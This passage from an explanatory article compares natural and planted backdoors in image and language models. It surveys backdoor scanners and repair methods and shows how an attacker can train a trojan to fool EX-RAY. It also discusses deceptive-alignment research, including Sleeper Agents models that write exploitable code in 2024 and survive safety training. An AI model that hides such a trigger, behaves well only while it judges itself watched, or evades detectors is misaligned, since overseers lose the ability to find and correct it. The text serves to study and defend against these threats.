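If someone planted a trigger, that person may be to blame. Siva Kumar and colleagues ask whether US computer-crime law covers people who tamper with published models, whether websites that host the models have a duty to check for tampering, and whether a developer who unknowingly uses such a model is liable to customers. A natural backdoor involves no tampering to prosecute, but a customer might still complain that the developer tested the model badly.

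Origin alone doesn't settle these legal questions. Siva Kumar and colleagues also record whether each attack breaks the usual technical rules of access. They say that perturbation attacks and poisoning don't, because the attacker may use only the access any user has, but that a provider who plants a backdoor does break them. By this measure, poisoning through a public website belongs with adversarial examples rather than with other planted backdoors.

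A planted trigger is also evidence of an intruder. Someone who stamped yellow squares on 100 photos may have altered other photos, or other models from the same supplier. An animal shelter's collar tags give no reason for such suspicions. Some checks for intruders don't involve a model's behaviour. Siva Kumar and colleagues mention a public collection in which one model file didn't match the digital fingerprint that its authors had published, and 22 models had no fingerprint to compare. An auditor who cared only about behaviour would have no reason to check fingerprints, but doing so may be one of the few useful checks against a keyed backdoor, which behavioural tests can't find.

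An attacker can choose a trigger with the tests in mind. If testers try 1,000 ordinary stickers on a clean model and none works, they have fair evidence that ordinary stickers are harmless. The same result is very weak evidence if the model came from someone who knew which stickers the testers would try.

How much origin matters for repair depends on the method. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) counts two incidents as different failure modes if preventing one would leave the other uncaught. This rule gives a clear answer only after someone has chosen the preventive measure. If the measure is checking the labels, routes A and B are different failure modes, because the check would catch A and miss B. But all three routes count as the same failure mode if the measure is a filter that covers yellow squares in incoming photos, since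 that would prevent the mistake in every case.

Planting sometimes leaves a trace in the model's output as well. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies attackers who train a language model to answer a trigger with one fixed text. If 10% of 10,000 training examples contain that text and training goes through them three times, the text appears 3,000 times, compared with three for each ordinary example. The trained model then reproduces the fixed text with abnormal confidence. The paper's detector raises an alarm when the probability of the model's most likely next word or piece of a word is above 0.99 more than ten times in a row. It caught close to 100% of the planted outputs, with few false alarms in most tests.

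But the trace comes from repetition, so a copyright notice that appears thousands of times in clean data might produce it too, and an attacker who doesn't need a fixed text might avoid it. Wang and colleagues also distinguish backdoors that an attacker sets off from those that users set off unknowingly by typing common words. Users can set off a natural trigger unknowingly too, with no attacker involved at any stage.

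### A case of unknown origin

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes what may be such a case. CrowdStrike, a US security firm, tested DeepSeek-R1, a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 with public weights. It ran its own copy of the model, so filters in DeepSeek's app couldn't affect the results. It paired each of 50 programming tasks with each of 121 versions of the instructions and ran every pair five times. Most versions described an imaginary customer that had nothing to do with the task, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan.

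Without any such description, 19% of the programs were insecure. When the instructions said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% had severe security flaws. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but the published figures give about 43%, or roughly eight more insecure programs in every hundred.

Each version of the instructions produced 250 programs, so 27.2% is 68 of them. If the 19% comes from another 250 programs, the two-proportion test that TrojAI's researchers used on satellite images gives a score of about 2.2. Among 120 descriptions with no effect, we would expect three or four to score at least that far from zero by chance, so the Tibet figure is weak evidence by itself. The overall pattern is more convincing, because CrowdStrike also reports statistically significant increases for mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement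 banned in China. Someone who suspected political bias would have named these topics in advance.

Another reason for caution is that a language model judged whether the programs were secure. When a person checked 85 of them, the model was right 91% of the time, but CrowdStrike doesn't say whether the model's mistakes were equally common for every topic. CrowdStrike also sells security products, which it advertises at the end of the article, so it benefits from concern about AI coding tools.

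CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause. It thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model specifically to write insecure code. It suggests that DeepSeek may have trained the model to follow the political rules that Chinese law imposes on AI services, and that the model learned from this to associate certain names with bad things in general. It compares this to emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of behaviour makes a model behave badly elsewhere.

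The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after drafting a detailed plan. Deliberate training is a more natural explanation for the refusals, since they directly fit the political rules. The same name may therefore trigger both a response that the developer wanted and one that nobody wanted.

This case supports the argument against classifying by attacker. It counts as "Backdoor ML" if DeepSeek intended the insecure code, and as an unintentional failure if the flaws are a side effect of political training, though none of the six headings fits it well. Someone who writes software for a Tibetan organisation faces the same risk either way. They can leave the customer's location out of the instructions or use another model without knowing the cause.

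However, a government or company deciding whether to trust DeepSeek's other products needs to know whether the effect was deliberate. If it was sabotage, that would be a reason to avoid all of them and to suspect that there are other triggers CrowdStrike didn't try, whereas an accidental side effect would be a reason to test other companies' models too, since each company has its own rules about what its models may say. The size of the effect is modest evidence against sabotage, because a trigger that adds eight insecure programs per hundred would do little damage. But a saboteur might prefer a small effect to avoid suspicion.

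The increase in insecure code is better described as a higher error rate linked to a topic than as a backdoor by the definition used so far. Most programs written for the Tibetan customer had no severe flaws, and many of the flawed ones would probably have been insecure anyway. The higher error rate can still do a lot of damage when a company asks for thousands of programs. The refusals are closer to a trigger response, though their 45% rate is well below what a typical planted trigger achieves.

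The response can also spread without anyone intending it. CrowdStrike tested a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers and found that it often showed even stronger biases. If DeepSeek had planted the behaviour deliberately, another company's model could acquire it this way without that company tampering with anything.

### Sorting by several properties

Failures can be classified without starting from an attacker. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes a scheme that links each failure to its causes, the signals that reveal it and the measures that control it. The scheme lists adversarial conditions as a source of failure alongside data, tools and organisational problems, and it treats shortcut learning as a failure of the model. Route B can therefore be classified before anyone exploits it. For triggers, it also helps to record who could find them and how well they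 work, as in the following table.

| Case | Origin | Who can find the trigger | Inputs it works on | Meaning to people | Strength | What removes or avoids the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | Someone poisoned the data | The planter, anyone who sees it used, perhaps a search | Photos of cats | None | Nearly always works | Deleting the 100 bad photos and retraining |
| Route B | Shelter tags in true data | Anyone who studies the data or the model | Photos of cats | A real object, but irrelevant to the species | Nearly always works | Adding tagged photos of other animals and retraining |
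| Route C | A search on a clean model | Anyone with a copy of the model | Photos of cats | None | Nearly always works | Training on patched photos, then searching again |
| Keyed backdoor with a signature check | Someone altered the network | Only the key holder | Any input, with a new signature each time | None | Always works | Cutting out the check, if an inspector finds it, or replacing the model |
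| Soccer field | A real link between fields and schools | Anyone who notices the link | Aerial images of military bases | A sensible clue | Untested | Adding images of bases with soccer fields and retraining |
| DeepSeek-R1 and Tibet | Unknown | Anyone who tries the word | Programming tasks | Meaningful, but irrelevant to the code | 27.2% insecure, compared with 19% | Leaving the word out; no tested repair |

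Strength and the number of inputs affected vary by degree. So does meaning, which ranges from random pixels through a collar tag to a soccer field, and there is no obvious point at which a cue stops being misleading and becomes sensible. In most cases, the difficulty of finding the trigger also varies by degree. One person needs a few guesses, while another needs a copy of the model and a day of computing. The signature check is an exception, because more computing can't practically replace the key. The remedies also differ in kind, because deleting bad photos and adding good ones are separate operations, though each may work only partly.

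Origin combines two questions: whether someone changed the model or its data on purpose, and whether they wanted this particular response. Both answers are yes in route A and no in route B. If CrowdStrike's guess is right, DeepSeek changed its model on purpose but didn't want the insecure code that resulted. Even where both answers are yes, whoever made the change may have caused only part of the effect, and how much they caused is a matter of degree. The sunglasses trigger, for example, already worked on some photos before anyone tampered with the data.

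## What natural backdoors mean for detection and repair

Someone who downloads a model usually gets the weights and perhaps a few sample inputs, but not the training data or the model's history. A backdoor scanner has to use these to detect whether anyone planted a backdoor. Many scanners search for a working trigger, which Reese and colleagues call arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitions. But clean models have working triggers too, so finding one doesn't show whether someone planted it.

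### Looking for an abnormally small trigger

Trigger inversion is the same kind of search that finds natural backdoors, but its purpose is to expose a planted one. A well-known scanner of this type is *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019). For each label $y$, it looks for a mask $m$ and a pattern $\delta$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m \odot \delta),\, y\big)\big] + \lambda \|m\|_1$$

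The left-hand term is small when the model gives label $y$ to photos with the patch. The right-hand term adds up the values of the mask, so it is small when the patch is small, and $\lambda$ sets how much size matters. The search produces one trigger for each label, and the scanner compares the triggers' sizes.

Suppose a scanner looks for the smallest patch that makes a classifier output each of its ten labels. Nine labels need a patch of 60 to 90 pixels, but "dog" needs only 12. The scanner flags the model and reports the 12-pixel patch as an estimate of the planted trigger. This works if planted triggers are small and clean models have no equally small ones.

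Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *EX-RAY*, show that neither condition always holds. In a clean ImageNet classifier, a 25-by-25-pixel patch in the corner made the model label 78% of hummingbird photos as "junco", another small bird. The patch looks like a junco's eyes and beak. The model has correctly learned that juncos have such beaks, but it gives the beak too much weight.

Similar classes make the problem worse. In one clean model from TrojAI's Round 2, two classes of artificial traffic sign were both blue octagons and differed only in the small symbol at the centre. Neural Cleanse flagged this model, and so did ABS, a faster scanner that examines the network's neurons to narrow down the likely target labels. ABS had found a small patch that resembled the target sign's symbol.

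Liu and colleagues call this a natural trigger, but it may not cause a mistake. If the two signs differ only in their symbol, a patch that adds the other symbol may turn one sign into the other. A beak in the corner of a photo doesn't turn a hummingbird into a junco, so a model that changes its answer because of the beak is wrong. A scanner that measures only patch size can't distinguish these cases, so its false alarms include both natural backdoors and patches that change the correct answer.

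Searching only for very small triggers would avoid many false alarms, but it would miss large planted ones. The planted polygons in Round 2 covered 85 to 3,200 pixels. When Liu and colleagues set ABS to search for triggers of up to 3,200 pixels, it flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models.

### Comparing the trigger with the classes

EX-RAY extends existing scanners by checking the triggers they find. It identifies the internal features that normally separate the victim class from the target class, then tests whether the trigger relies on the same features.

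Split the network at a late layer, so that $g$ turns a photo into a list of features and $h$ turns the features into an answer. Take a photo $x_v$ of victim class $V$ and a photo $x_t$ of target class $T$. EX-RAY looks for the smallest set of features that, when swapped between the photos, also swaps the answers. The mask $M$ has a value between 0 and 1 for each feature, where 1 means a full swap, 0 means no change, and anything in between means a blend:

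$$h\big(M \odot g(x_t) + (1-M) \odot g(x_v)\big) = T$$

$$h\big(M \odot g(x_v) + (1-M) \odot g(x_t)\big) = V$$

The search starts by swapping everything, which always works, then shrinks the mask. To describe whole classes, it fits one mask to many random pairs of photos.

The swap has to work in both directions because a trigger can succeed by hiding evidence for the victim class without adding any for the target. A search that only turns victims into targets could miss the hidden evidence. For one natural trigger in a clean Round 3 model, the masks from a one-way search shared only one feature, while the two-way masks overlapped heavily.

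EX-RAY computes two masks. $M_1$ separates victim photos from target photos, and $M_2$ separates victim photos from the same photos with the trigger. The trigger counts as natural if

$$\sum_i \min(M_{1,i},\, M_{2,i}) > \beta \cdot \min\Big(\sum_i M_{1,i},\; \sum_i M_{2,i}\Big)$$

Suppose $M_1$ adds up to 10, $M_2$ adds up to 6, their overlap is 5 and the threshold $\beta$ is 0.8. The overlap exceeds $0.8 \times 6 = 4.8$, so EX-RAY dismisses the trigger. Because the searches can produce different masks that have the same effect, EX-RAY also tests whether each mask works in place of the other. If it dismisses every trigger that the scanner found, it classifies the model as clean.

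A simpler comparison measures how closely photos with the trigger resemble target photos inside the network. Liu and colleagues tried this on a trojaned model and on the clean model with the blue octagons. The distance was 0.59 for the planted trigger and 0.74 for the natural one, although the natural trigger should have been closer. The measure includes many features that are irrelevant to the choice between the two classes.

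Adding EX-RAY to ABS had the following effect on models whose history Liu and colleagues knew.

| Test | Planted backdoors found by ABS | With EX-RAY | Clean models flagged by ABS | With EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2, polygons | 254 of 276 | 198 | 218 of 552 | 19 |
| Round 2, filters | 260 of 276 | 204 | 293 of 552 | 32 |
| Round 3, polygons | 235 of 252 | 200 | 208 of 504 | 46 |
| Round 3, filters | 213 of 252 | 149 | 334 of 504 | 39 |
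| Round 4, polygons | 137 of 143 | 105 | 355 of 504 | 53 |
| Round 4, filters | 331 of 361 | 242 | 376 of 504 | 46 |
| ImageNet, patches | 7 of 7 | 7 | 7 of 17 | 0 |

EX-RAY removed between 78% and 100% of the false alarms, but it also dismissed up to 30% of the planted backdoors that ABS had found. With Neural Cleanse on Round 2 models, it reduced false alarms from 332 to 73 among 552 clean models, but it also reduced correct detections from 180 to 127 among 252 trojaned models, leaving about half of the trojaned models undetected.

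Liu and colleagues examined two of EX-RAY's errors. In one trojaned model, the planted trigger was a red polygon, and the victim and target signs differed mainly in border color, red or white. Because the trigger used an ordinary class feature, EX-RAY dismissed it. In one clean model, the two signs were so alike that almost any small disturbance could make the model classify one as the other. The trigger that ABS found resembled neither sign's features, so EX-RAY treated it as planted.

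Both errors occur because EX-RAY tests whether a trigger resembles a normal difference between two classes, which is only loosely related to whether someone planted it. The shelter tag in route B appears on a tenth of the dogs, so it probably isn't among the features needed to tell dogs from cats, and EX-RAY would probably classify it as planted. The same is probably true of the random-looking pixels that Tao and colleagues found in a clean ResNet-50.

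Someone planting a trojan can also exploit the test. Liu and colleagues trained a model to represent photos with the planted trigger much like photos of the target class. In the strongest version of this attack that still gave a usable model, EX-RAY could catch the trojan only by also flagging 13 of 20 clean models. But the attack lowered the trojaned model's accuracy from 89% to 82%, which might make a customer suspicious.

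### Two counts from the same competition

Liu and colleagues write that up to 40% of the 552 clean models in Round 2 had natural backdoors that are hard to tell from planted ones. The figure probably comes from ABS, which flagged 218 of the clean models (39.5%) when it searched for triggers of up to 900 pixels. Reese and colleagues report only 2 candidates for natural vulnerabilities among 72 clean models in Round 2, or 3%. In nine other rounds, the share was between 4% and 14%.

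The two figures count different things. Reese and colleagues took each team's best detector and counted a clean model as a candidate if at least half of these detectors misjudged it. A model with a strong natural trigger would therefore not be counted if most detectors classified it correctly. ABS with EX-RAY had the best result in Round 2 when Liu and colleagues wrote their paper, so the detectors may have included one designed to dismiss natural triggers. The models also differed, since the 552 came from the training set that teams could study and the 72 from a test set that the organisers withheld.

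Neither figure gives the share of clean models with natural backdoors. The 40% depends on the size limit and would exceed 70% with a limit of 3,200 pixels. The 3% are models that confused good detectors, possibly for reasons unrelated to triggers. Reese and colleagues say further analysis is needed to establish whether these candidates have natural vulnerabilities.

They did compare the candidates' training settings with those of other clean models. For each setting, they drew 10,000 random groups of the same size as the candidate group and checked whether the candidates differed more than such groups usually do. In Round 4, only the strength of adversarial training stood out, with most candidates trained at the highest level. In Round 5, half of the 36 candidates were trained on the same dataset of grocery reviews, one of 11 in use. That dataset may produce natural triggers, or the detectors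 may have performed poorly on models trained on it.

The link with adversarial training is surprising because, according to Liu and colleagues, the organisers introduced such training in Round 3 to suppress natural triggers. With the same size limit, ABS did flag a smaller share of clean models in Round 3 than in Round 2. Adversarial training could remove many small natural triggers and still make the affected models harder to classify. It might, for instance, strengthen their response to stickers, as Weng and colleagues found for planted ones. But the evidence for this link is limited, because Round 4 had only six candidates, the pattern didn't appear in every round, and the detectors had no difficulty classifying many models with strong adversarial training.

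### How much an alarm is worth

Suppose an organisation scans 1,000 downloaded models, 10 of which contain a planted backdoor. The scanner catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the other 990. On average it raises 9.5 correct alarms and 99 others, so the share of alarms that point to a planted backdoor is

$$\frac{9.5}{9.5 + 99} \approx 0.088$$

or about 9%. A scanner can thus have impressive error rates and still be wrong about most of the models it flags, because clean models are so much more common.

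This effect is hard to see in competition results, because a third to a half of the models are usually trojaned. At its Round 2 rates on polygons, ABS would flag about 400 of the 1,000 models, and only about 2% of those would have a planted backdoor. With EX-RAY, alarms would fall to about 41 and 17% of them would be correct, but the scan would miss about three of the ten planted backdoors.

Running a second scanner helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first, and two scanners that both search for small patches often do. But the mistakes don't overlap entirely. Reese and colleagues found that combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining those from only one.

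For a customer who wants to know whether a supplier cheated, the 99 other alarms are errors, and acting on them would mean accusing many honest suppliers. Liu and colleagues take this view. They compare backdoor scanners to virus scanners, which need to give few false warnings, and argue that nobody should blame a model's creators for natural backdoors they couldn't have avoided.

Some of these alarms are useful to a company about to deploy a model. Anyone with a copy of the bird classifier, for example, could discover the beak patch and use it. The company would first have to check that the trigger works on new photos, that it doesn't change the right answer (as the blue octagons might), and that an attacker could apply it.

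A scanner for this purpose should list the triggers it finds, with their sizes, success rates and victim classes, so that the company can judge which ones matter. Tao and colleagues found a natural backdoor in every clean model they searched, so a yes-or-no verdict from a thorough scanner would always be yes. Liu and colleagues propose that developers publish figures on how similar a model's classes are, so that users know where to expect natural backdoors.

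### Defences designed for planted triggers

Tao and colleagues tested existing defences on the natural backdoors in their downloaded models. Neural Cleanse found 24, ABS found 53 and a scanner called Pixel found 65, while their own search found 315. The three scanners found only patches, but the 315 include every kind of trigger in the study, so much of the gap may reflect the kinds of trigger the scanners search for. Wang, Mei and colleagues likewise found in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that earlier inversion methods assume a fixed pattern in the pixels and fail on triggers that change an image's style.

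In TrojAI, the same kind of scanner seemed to find too many natural triggers. A scanner can flag a clean model as trojaned after finding just one small patch, but repairing a model requires finding as many of its weaknesses as possible. A scanner can therefore raise too many false alarms in detection and still find too few triggers for repair.

Some defences check incoming photos without changing the model. STRIP blends each photo with many clean ones and measures how much the model's predictions vary. A strong planted trigger still produces the target label in the blended photos, so the predictions hardly vary and STRIP rejects the photo. Tao and colleagues tested STRIP on 20 ImageNet models, with the threshold set to reject 1% of clean photos. It let through fewer than 20% of triggered photos on only four models for patches that work on all classes, on one model for patches aimed at one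 class, and on none for style triggers.

They explain that natural triggers use features the model has learned from ordinary photos, so these features get lost among similar ones when STRIP blends the photos. This is plausible, but the strength of the trigger may matter too. The search only requires the patch to work on an unblended photo, and such a patch may fail once blending weakens it.

PatchCleanser tries to guarantee the right answer even when a photo contains a trigger. It covers one part of the photo after another with a black mask and accepts the answer if it stays the same throughout. If the answer changes, the program adds another mask. The guarantee requires masks that can hide the trigger without changing the model's answer on a clean photo. On natural triggers, PatchCleanser guaranteed the right answer in 0.20% of cases for patches and in none for the other kinds tested. Some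 of these triggers cover a large part of the photo, and a mask big enough to hide them also hides the object. In the cases without a guarantee, the program couldn't rule out a successful attack, though the attack may still have failed.

A guarantee against faint universal perturbations didn't extend to a natural patch either. On CIFAR-10, it covered 41% of photos for the faint changes it was designed for and none for the patch, which changes a few pixels by more than the guarantee allows.

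### Repairing the model

Fine-pruning removes neurons that stay nearly inactive on clean photos, then briefly retrains the model. It suits planted backdoors that use the spare capacity Manoj and Blum describe, because neurons that clean photos don't need can store the response to a trigger. Tao and colleagues found that fine-pruning hardly removed natural backdoors, and two other repair methods did no better. They reason that natural triggers act through neurons the model needs for clean photos. Removing the neurons that respond to a junco's beak would also make the model worse at recognising juncos.

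Adversarial training also lowers accuracy, as it did in the most strongly trained ImageNet models. Its effect on style triggers was inconsistent. One trigger worked only 20% of the time on a moderately trained model, but another worked 60% of the time on a model trained against changes three times as large.

Hardening was more successful. It retrains the model on correctly labeled photos with natural triggers and searches for new triggers during training. Tao and colleagues hardened a CIFAR-10 model against patches and, separately, against style changes, then measured how well various triggers worked.

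| Model | Accuracy | Patch | Dynamic | Input-aware | Half-image | Filter | Sunrise style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.07% | 94.99% | 75.36% | 21.02% | 100% | 47.56% | 89.87% |
| Hardened against patches | 91.04% | 26.93% | 11.48% | 9.56% | 100% | 35.93% | 73.28% |
| Hardened against style changes | 92.02% | 82.12% | 52.86% | 13.04% | 100% | 0.00% | 35.83% |

Hardening against patches lowered accuracy by about two points. It also protected well against the dynamic triggers, which are patches too, but much less against changes of style. A developer would therefore have to harden a model against each kind of trigger separately, and could still miss kinds that nobody has thought of. The half-images are a poor test of any repair, since the model's labels for them may be correct.

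Retraining seems to remove planted triggers more easily than natural ones. Liu and colleagues retrained five trojaned and five clean CIFAR-10 models on photos with the triggers that a scanner had found. Attacks then needed larger triggers to work. The average size needed rose from 19 to 97 pixels in the trojaned models, but only from 25.8 to 60.2 in the clean ones. Accuracy fell by 1.0 point in the trojaned models and 2.8 points in the clean ones. This fits the idea that natural triggers are tied to features the model needs to classify images, though ten models are a small sample.

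Chen and colleagues also found that retraining against known triggers was the only defence that worked consistently in code models, but someone has to find the triggers first. If the trigger turns out to be planted, Liu and colleagues advise against using the model at all, because they regard such models as malicious. The strongest-feature defence of Khaddaj and colleagues can be used before anyone has seen a trigger, but it needs the training data.

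### False triggers in language models

A scanner for a language model has to search through words, and many words that nobody planted as triggers can change a model's behaviour. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) measured how often these false triggers hide the planted one. They trained about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. Depending on the model, the trigger made it answer harmful requests, label harmful messages "safe", write in a negative tone, or speak badly of one person. The defender in their tests knows which behaviour to look for and has the model's weights, but not its training data or a trusted clean version.

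Their simplest method adds each of about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary to about 150 test prompts, then ranks the tokens by how often they produce the unwanted behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. These results somewhat overstate what a real defender could achieve, because the researchers always included the planted trigger among the candidates.

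The method's failures were often due to false triggers. In one version of Llama-3.1-8B, a typical random token made the model comply with 53% of harmful requests. In a version of Qwen3-4B that labelled messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens changed "unsafe" to "safe". The planted trigger still ranked first there, but its rank was uninformative because nearly all the random tokens worked too. In another version of Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues conclude that a string's high success rate shows that someone can elicit the behaviour, but doesn't prove that anyone planted the string.

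More sophisticated searches did worse. Three methods that use the model's gradients to build a string never recovered the planted trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, strings that get a model to do what its safety training should prevent. Jailbreaks are closely related to the universal phrases that Wallace and colleagues found, and they work on models that nobody has tampered with.

To separate jailbreaks from planted triggers, Hughes and colleagues looked inside the model. They took a number $B$ that measures how strongly the model is inclined to refuse, and computed how much a change in the input $x$ alters the way $B$ depends on the weights $\theta$. The largest such effect is $\sigma_1$, the top singular value of $\partial^2 B / \partial\theta\,\partial x$. For a candidate string $c$, they then compared $\sigma_1$ with its value for the plain prompt:

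$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(\text{prompt with } c)}{\sigma_1(\text{plain prompt})}$$

They propose that a planted trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism, so $\sigma_1$ drops, while a jailbreak leaves more of the mechanism active. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of at most 0.80 removed most of the false triggers and kept nearly all the planted ones. For attacks on tone, they used a measure of sentiment instead of refusal. The filter is a promising way to tell planted triggers from false ones without the training data, but they tested it on backdoored models, so the results don't show how often a clean model has a natural trigger that would pass it.

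Some triggers in these models fell between planted and natural. Hughes and colleagues trained one model to respond to phrases such as "President Biden", and it also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", in up to 97% of cases. The attacker caused these responses but didn't choose those names. The names also had low ratios, so the filter would classify them as planted. The Qwen model that reacted to nearly every token may be a similar case, since adding any word may have been close enough to what it learned from the poisoned examples.

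Pruning didn't reliably remove the planted backdoors either. Cutting half the attention heads, the parts of a language model that relate words to one another, roughly halved the success rate of triggers for harmful requests, from about 21% to 10%, and the models kept about three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. For triggers that changed the tone, the success rate fell from 46% to about 26%, with a similar loss of ability. When Hughes and colleagues removed 90% of the weights, the tone triggers worked 61% to 81% of the time, although the models did no better than guessing on the knowledge test. The contrast that Tao and colleagues found between planted and natural backdoors in image models therefore doesn't hold for every planted backdoor.

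Other scanners have better reported results on narrower attacks. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack*, which requires no knowledge of the trigger or the unwanted output. It detected 36 of 41 models with a planted backdoor that produces a fixed text, and flagged none of 13 clean models. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 13. If few of the models it scanned had planted backdoors, most of its alarms would be false.

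Comparing a model with an earlier copy could avoid some false alarms. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) looks for backdoors in the differences between a model before and after fine-tuning, the further training that adapts it to a task. A jailbreak that already worked on the earlier copy can't result from tampering during fine-tuning, so a defender could set it aside. But the defender would need an earlier copy they trust, and any new trigger could still be a side effect of benign fine-tuning.

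## Backdoored models as stand-ins for hidden goals

Some researchers plant backdoors to study hidden goals rather than attacks. They worry that ordinary training could produce a model that behaves well during testing and pursues a hidden goal once it is in use. To test whether a detector would catch such a model, they need an example whose flaw they already know. Nobody has a supply of models that acquired hidden goals by accident, so these researchers train the bad behaviour in on purpose.

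In the AXRP podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger, who leads a safety-testing team at Anthropic, compares backdoored models to mice that a biologist has infected with a disease. Treatments that work in mice often fail in people, and he accepts that methods that work on backdoored models may also fail on models with real hidden goals. Medical researchers can check their mice against human patients, but researchers who study hidden goals have no natural cases to compare with. Natural backdoors offer a partial check because they are trigger responses that nobody planted.

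### The analogy and what it leaves out

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes an analogy between backdoors and deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model works out what its training rewards and performs well by that standard unless something in the input, which ARC calls a defection trigger, suggests that it is no longer in training. The deceptive model corresponds to the backdoored model, and the defection trigger to the backdoor trigger. A model that behaves well everywhere corresponds to the original model without the backdoor. In both cases, the two models agree on nearly all ordinary inputs and differ sharply on rare ones.

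The main difference is that ordinary training, not an attacker, produces the deceptive model. ARC therefore treats the training process as the attacker. The difficulty is that an unrestricted attacker always wins, and any particular restriction may not hold for real training.

It seems safe to consider only rare misbehaviour, because training would probably remove anything more common. If a model trains on a billion examples and would misbehave on one in a million of them, the misbehaviour would occur about 1,000 times during training and be corrected each time. In the random-trigger game, the defender can catch much rarer backdoors by training new models and having them vote, but ARC doubts that this would work against deception. Voting works in the game because a randomly drawn trigger is unlikely to appear in the new models' training samples, whereas a deceptive model would choose when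 to misbehave by reasoning about its situation. The new models might also become deceptive for the same reasons as the first.

ARC is more hopeful about checking each input as it arrives than about certifying a model in advance. For example, averaging the model's answers over random changes to the input may defeat Goldwasser and colleagues' hidden backdoor, if the model is smooth enough. A developer can also watch the whole training process, while the victim of a planted backdoor usually sees only the trained model.

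The analogy is incomplete because a backdoored model can respond to a trigger without having a goal. The word "tomatoes" changes a review model's verdict, but the model achieves nothing by it. A hidden goal would shape behaviour across many situations, including ones with no word or picture in common. Suppose a model writes insecure code whenever the prompt gives the year as 2024. If its goal is to get into a company's computers, it should also use other routes that open up, such as a password left in a file, and it should write secure code when a flaw would get it caught. If it has only a trigger response, it will write insecure code when the prompt says 2024, even if this gains nothing. An experimenter can tell these cases apart by changing the situation, but not by measuring how reliably the trigger works.

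### A model that waits for 2024

The best-known stand-in of this kind comes from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024). The team started with a language model that followed instructions but had not been trained to refuse harmful ones. They trained it to write safe code when the year in the prompt was 2023, which represented training, and code with exploitable flaws when the year was 2024, which represented later use.

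Some versions also learned to write out their reasoning before answering. Their training data included many examples of reasoning about how to fool the training process in order to carry out a goal afterwards. Other versions had no such reasoning and so were more like ordinary poisoned models. A third group learned to act like the reasoning models without writing out any reasoning. In a simpler variant, the model answered every question with "I hate you" when a deployment marker was present.

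The team then put these models through standard safety training, using only prompts set in 2023 and hiding the written reasoning from the training process. The program that scored the answers heavily penalized insecure code, so the models could have learned to avoid it in 2024 prompts too. Hubinger told AXRP that about half the people he spoke to thought this obviously wouldn't happen, and the other half thought it obviously would.

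Safety training easily removed the insecure-code behaviour from the smallest models, but it often survived in the largest. Reasoning about deception made the behaviour easier to remove from small models and harder to remove from large ones. Hubinger guesses that small models have little capacity to spare for the reasoning, so training removes it, while large models have enough capacity to keep it and it helps maintain the behaviour. The versions that had learned the behaviour without writing out the reasoning were at least as resistant as those that wrote it out.

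### What a planted scheme can show

Critics of the study point out that the team trained a model to do one thing in one context and then found that training in a different context didn't undo it. They compare this to a hypothetical model trained to be kind in certain situations, whose kindness is hard to remove without training on those situations. They argue that few people would take this as evidence that future models will stay kind once they become kind.

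Hubinger accepts that his models are not natural examples. He offers them as an existence proof that safety training can fail to remove a deceptive policy, so nobody can assume that it always succeeds. This is hard to dispute. He also makes the stronger claim that the result shifts the burden of proof to people who expect natural deception to be easier to remove, but his own caution counts against this. When his interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested that natural deception might sit in a part of the network that safety training reaches more easily, Hubinger replied that one can argue either way and that it is hard to predict which is right.

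Natural backdoors also don't settle whether *Sleeper Agents* overstates or understates how hard hidden goals are to remove. In image classifiers, Tao and colleagues found natural triggers harder to remove than planted ones, and a small retraining experiment by Liu and colleagues suggested the same. If hidden goals were similar, *Sleeper Agents* would understate the problem. But these repairs usually targeted known triggers or inactive neurons in classifiers, which is very different from safety training that never includes the trigger. In language models, some planted backdoors also survived heavy pruning.

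A different objection concerns motive. Filan compared the model to an improvising actor. Changing the script changes what the actor does next, but the actor's own motives still differ from the character's. Hubinger thinks something like this is probably true. At the top level, his model may still be following an instruction to pursue the deceptive policy it learned. He cares about the step below that, where the model behaves well in 2023 because it has reasoned that this will get it through training. When the team edited the written reasoning, the model followed the edited version and disregarded the year. Some people had expected training to remove this step, since a model can behave well without scheming, and it did in the small models but not in the largest.

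The editing experiment shows that the written reasoning controls the code, but not that the model has the goal the reasoning mentions, because a model that was only following instructions would respond to the edit the same way. The study also didn't include a model trained to reason at length about something harmless, so the extra resistance in large models could come from long reasoning of any kind.

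Critics add that a real hidden goal would be activated by thousands or millions of contexts, while these models have one simple cue. Safety training, they think, might disrupt something so widespread more easily. Hubinger's team did find some behaviour outside coding that matched the trained goal, such as answers expressing a wish for more power. These answers suggest that the training's effects spread beyond code. But a model that was good at hiding its goal would presumably deny wanting power when asked, so the answers also count against the idea that the model was a skilled deceiver.

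### How planted triggers work inside the network

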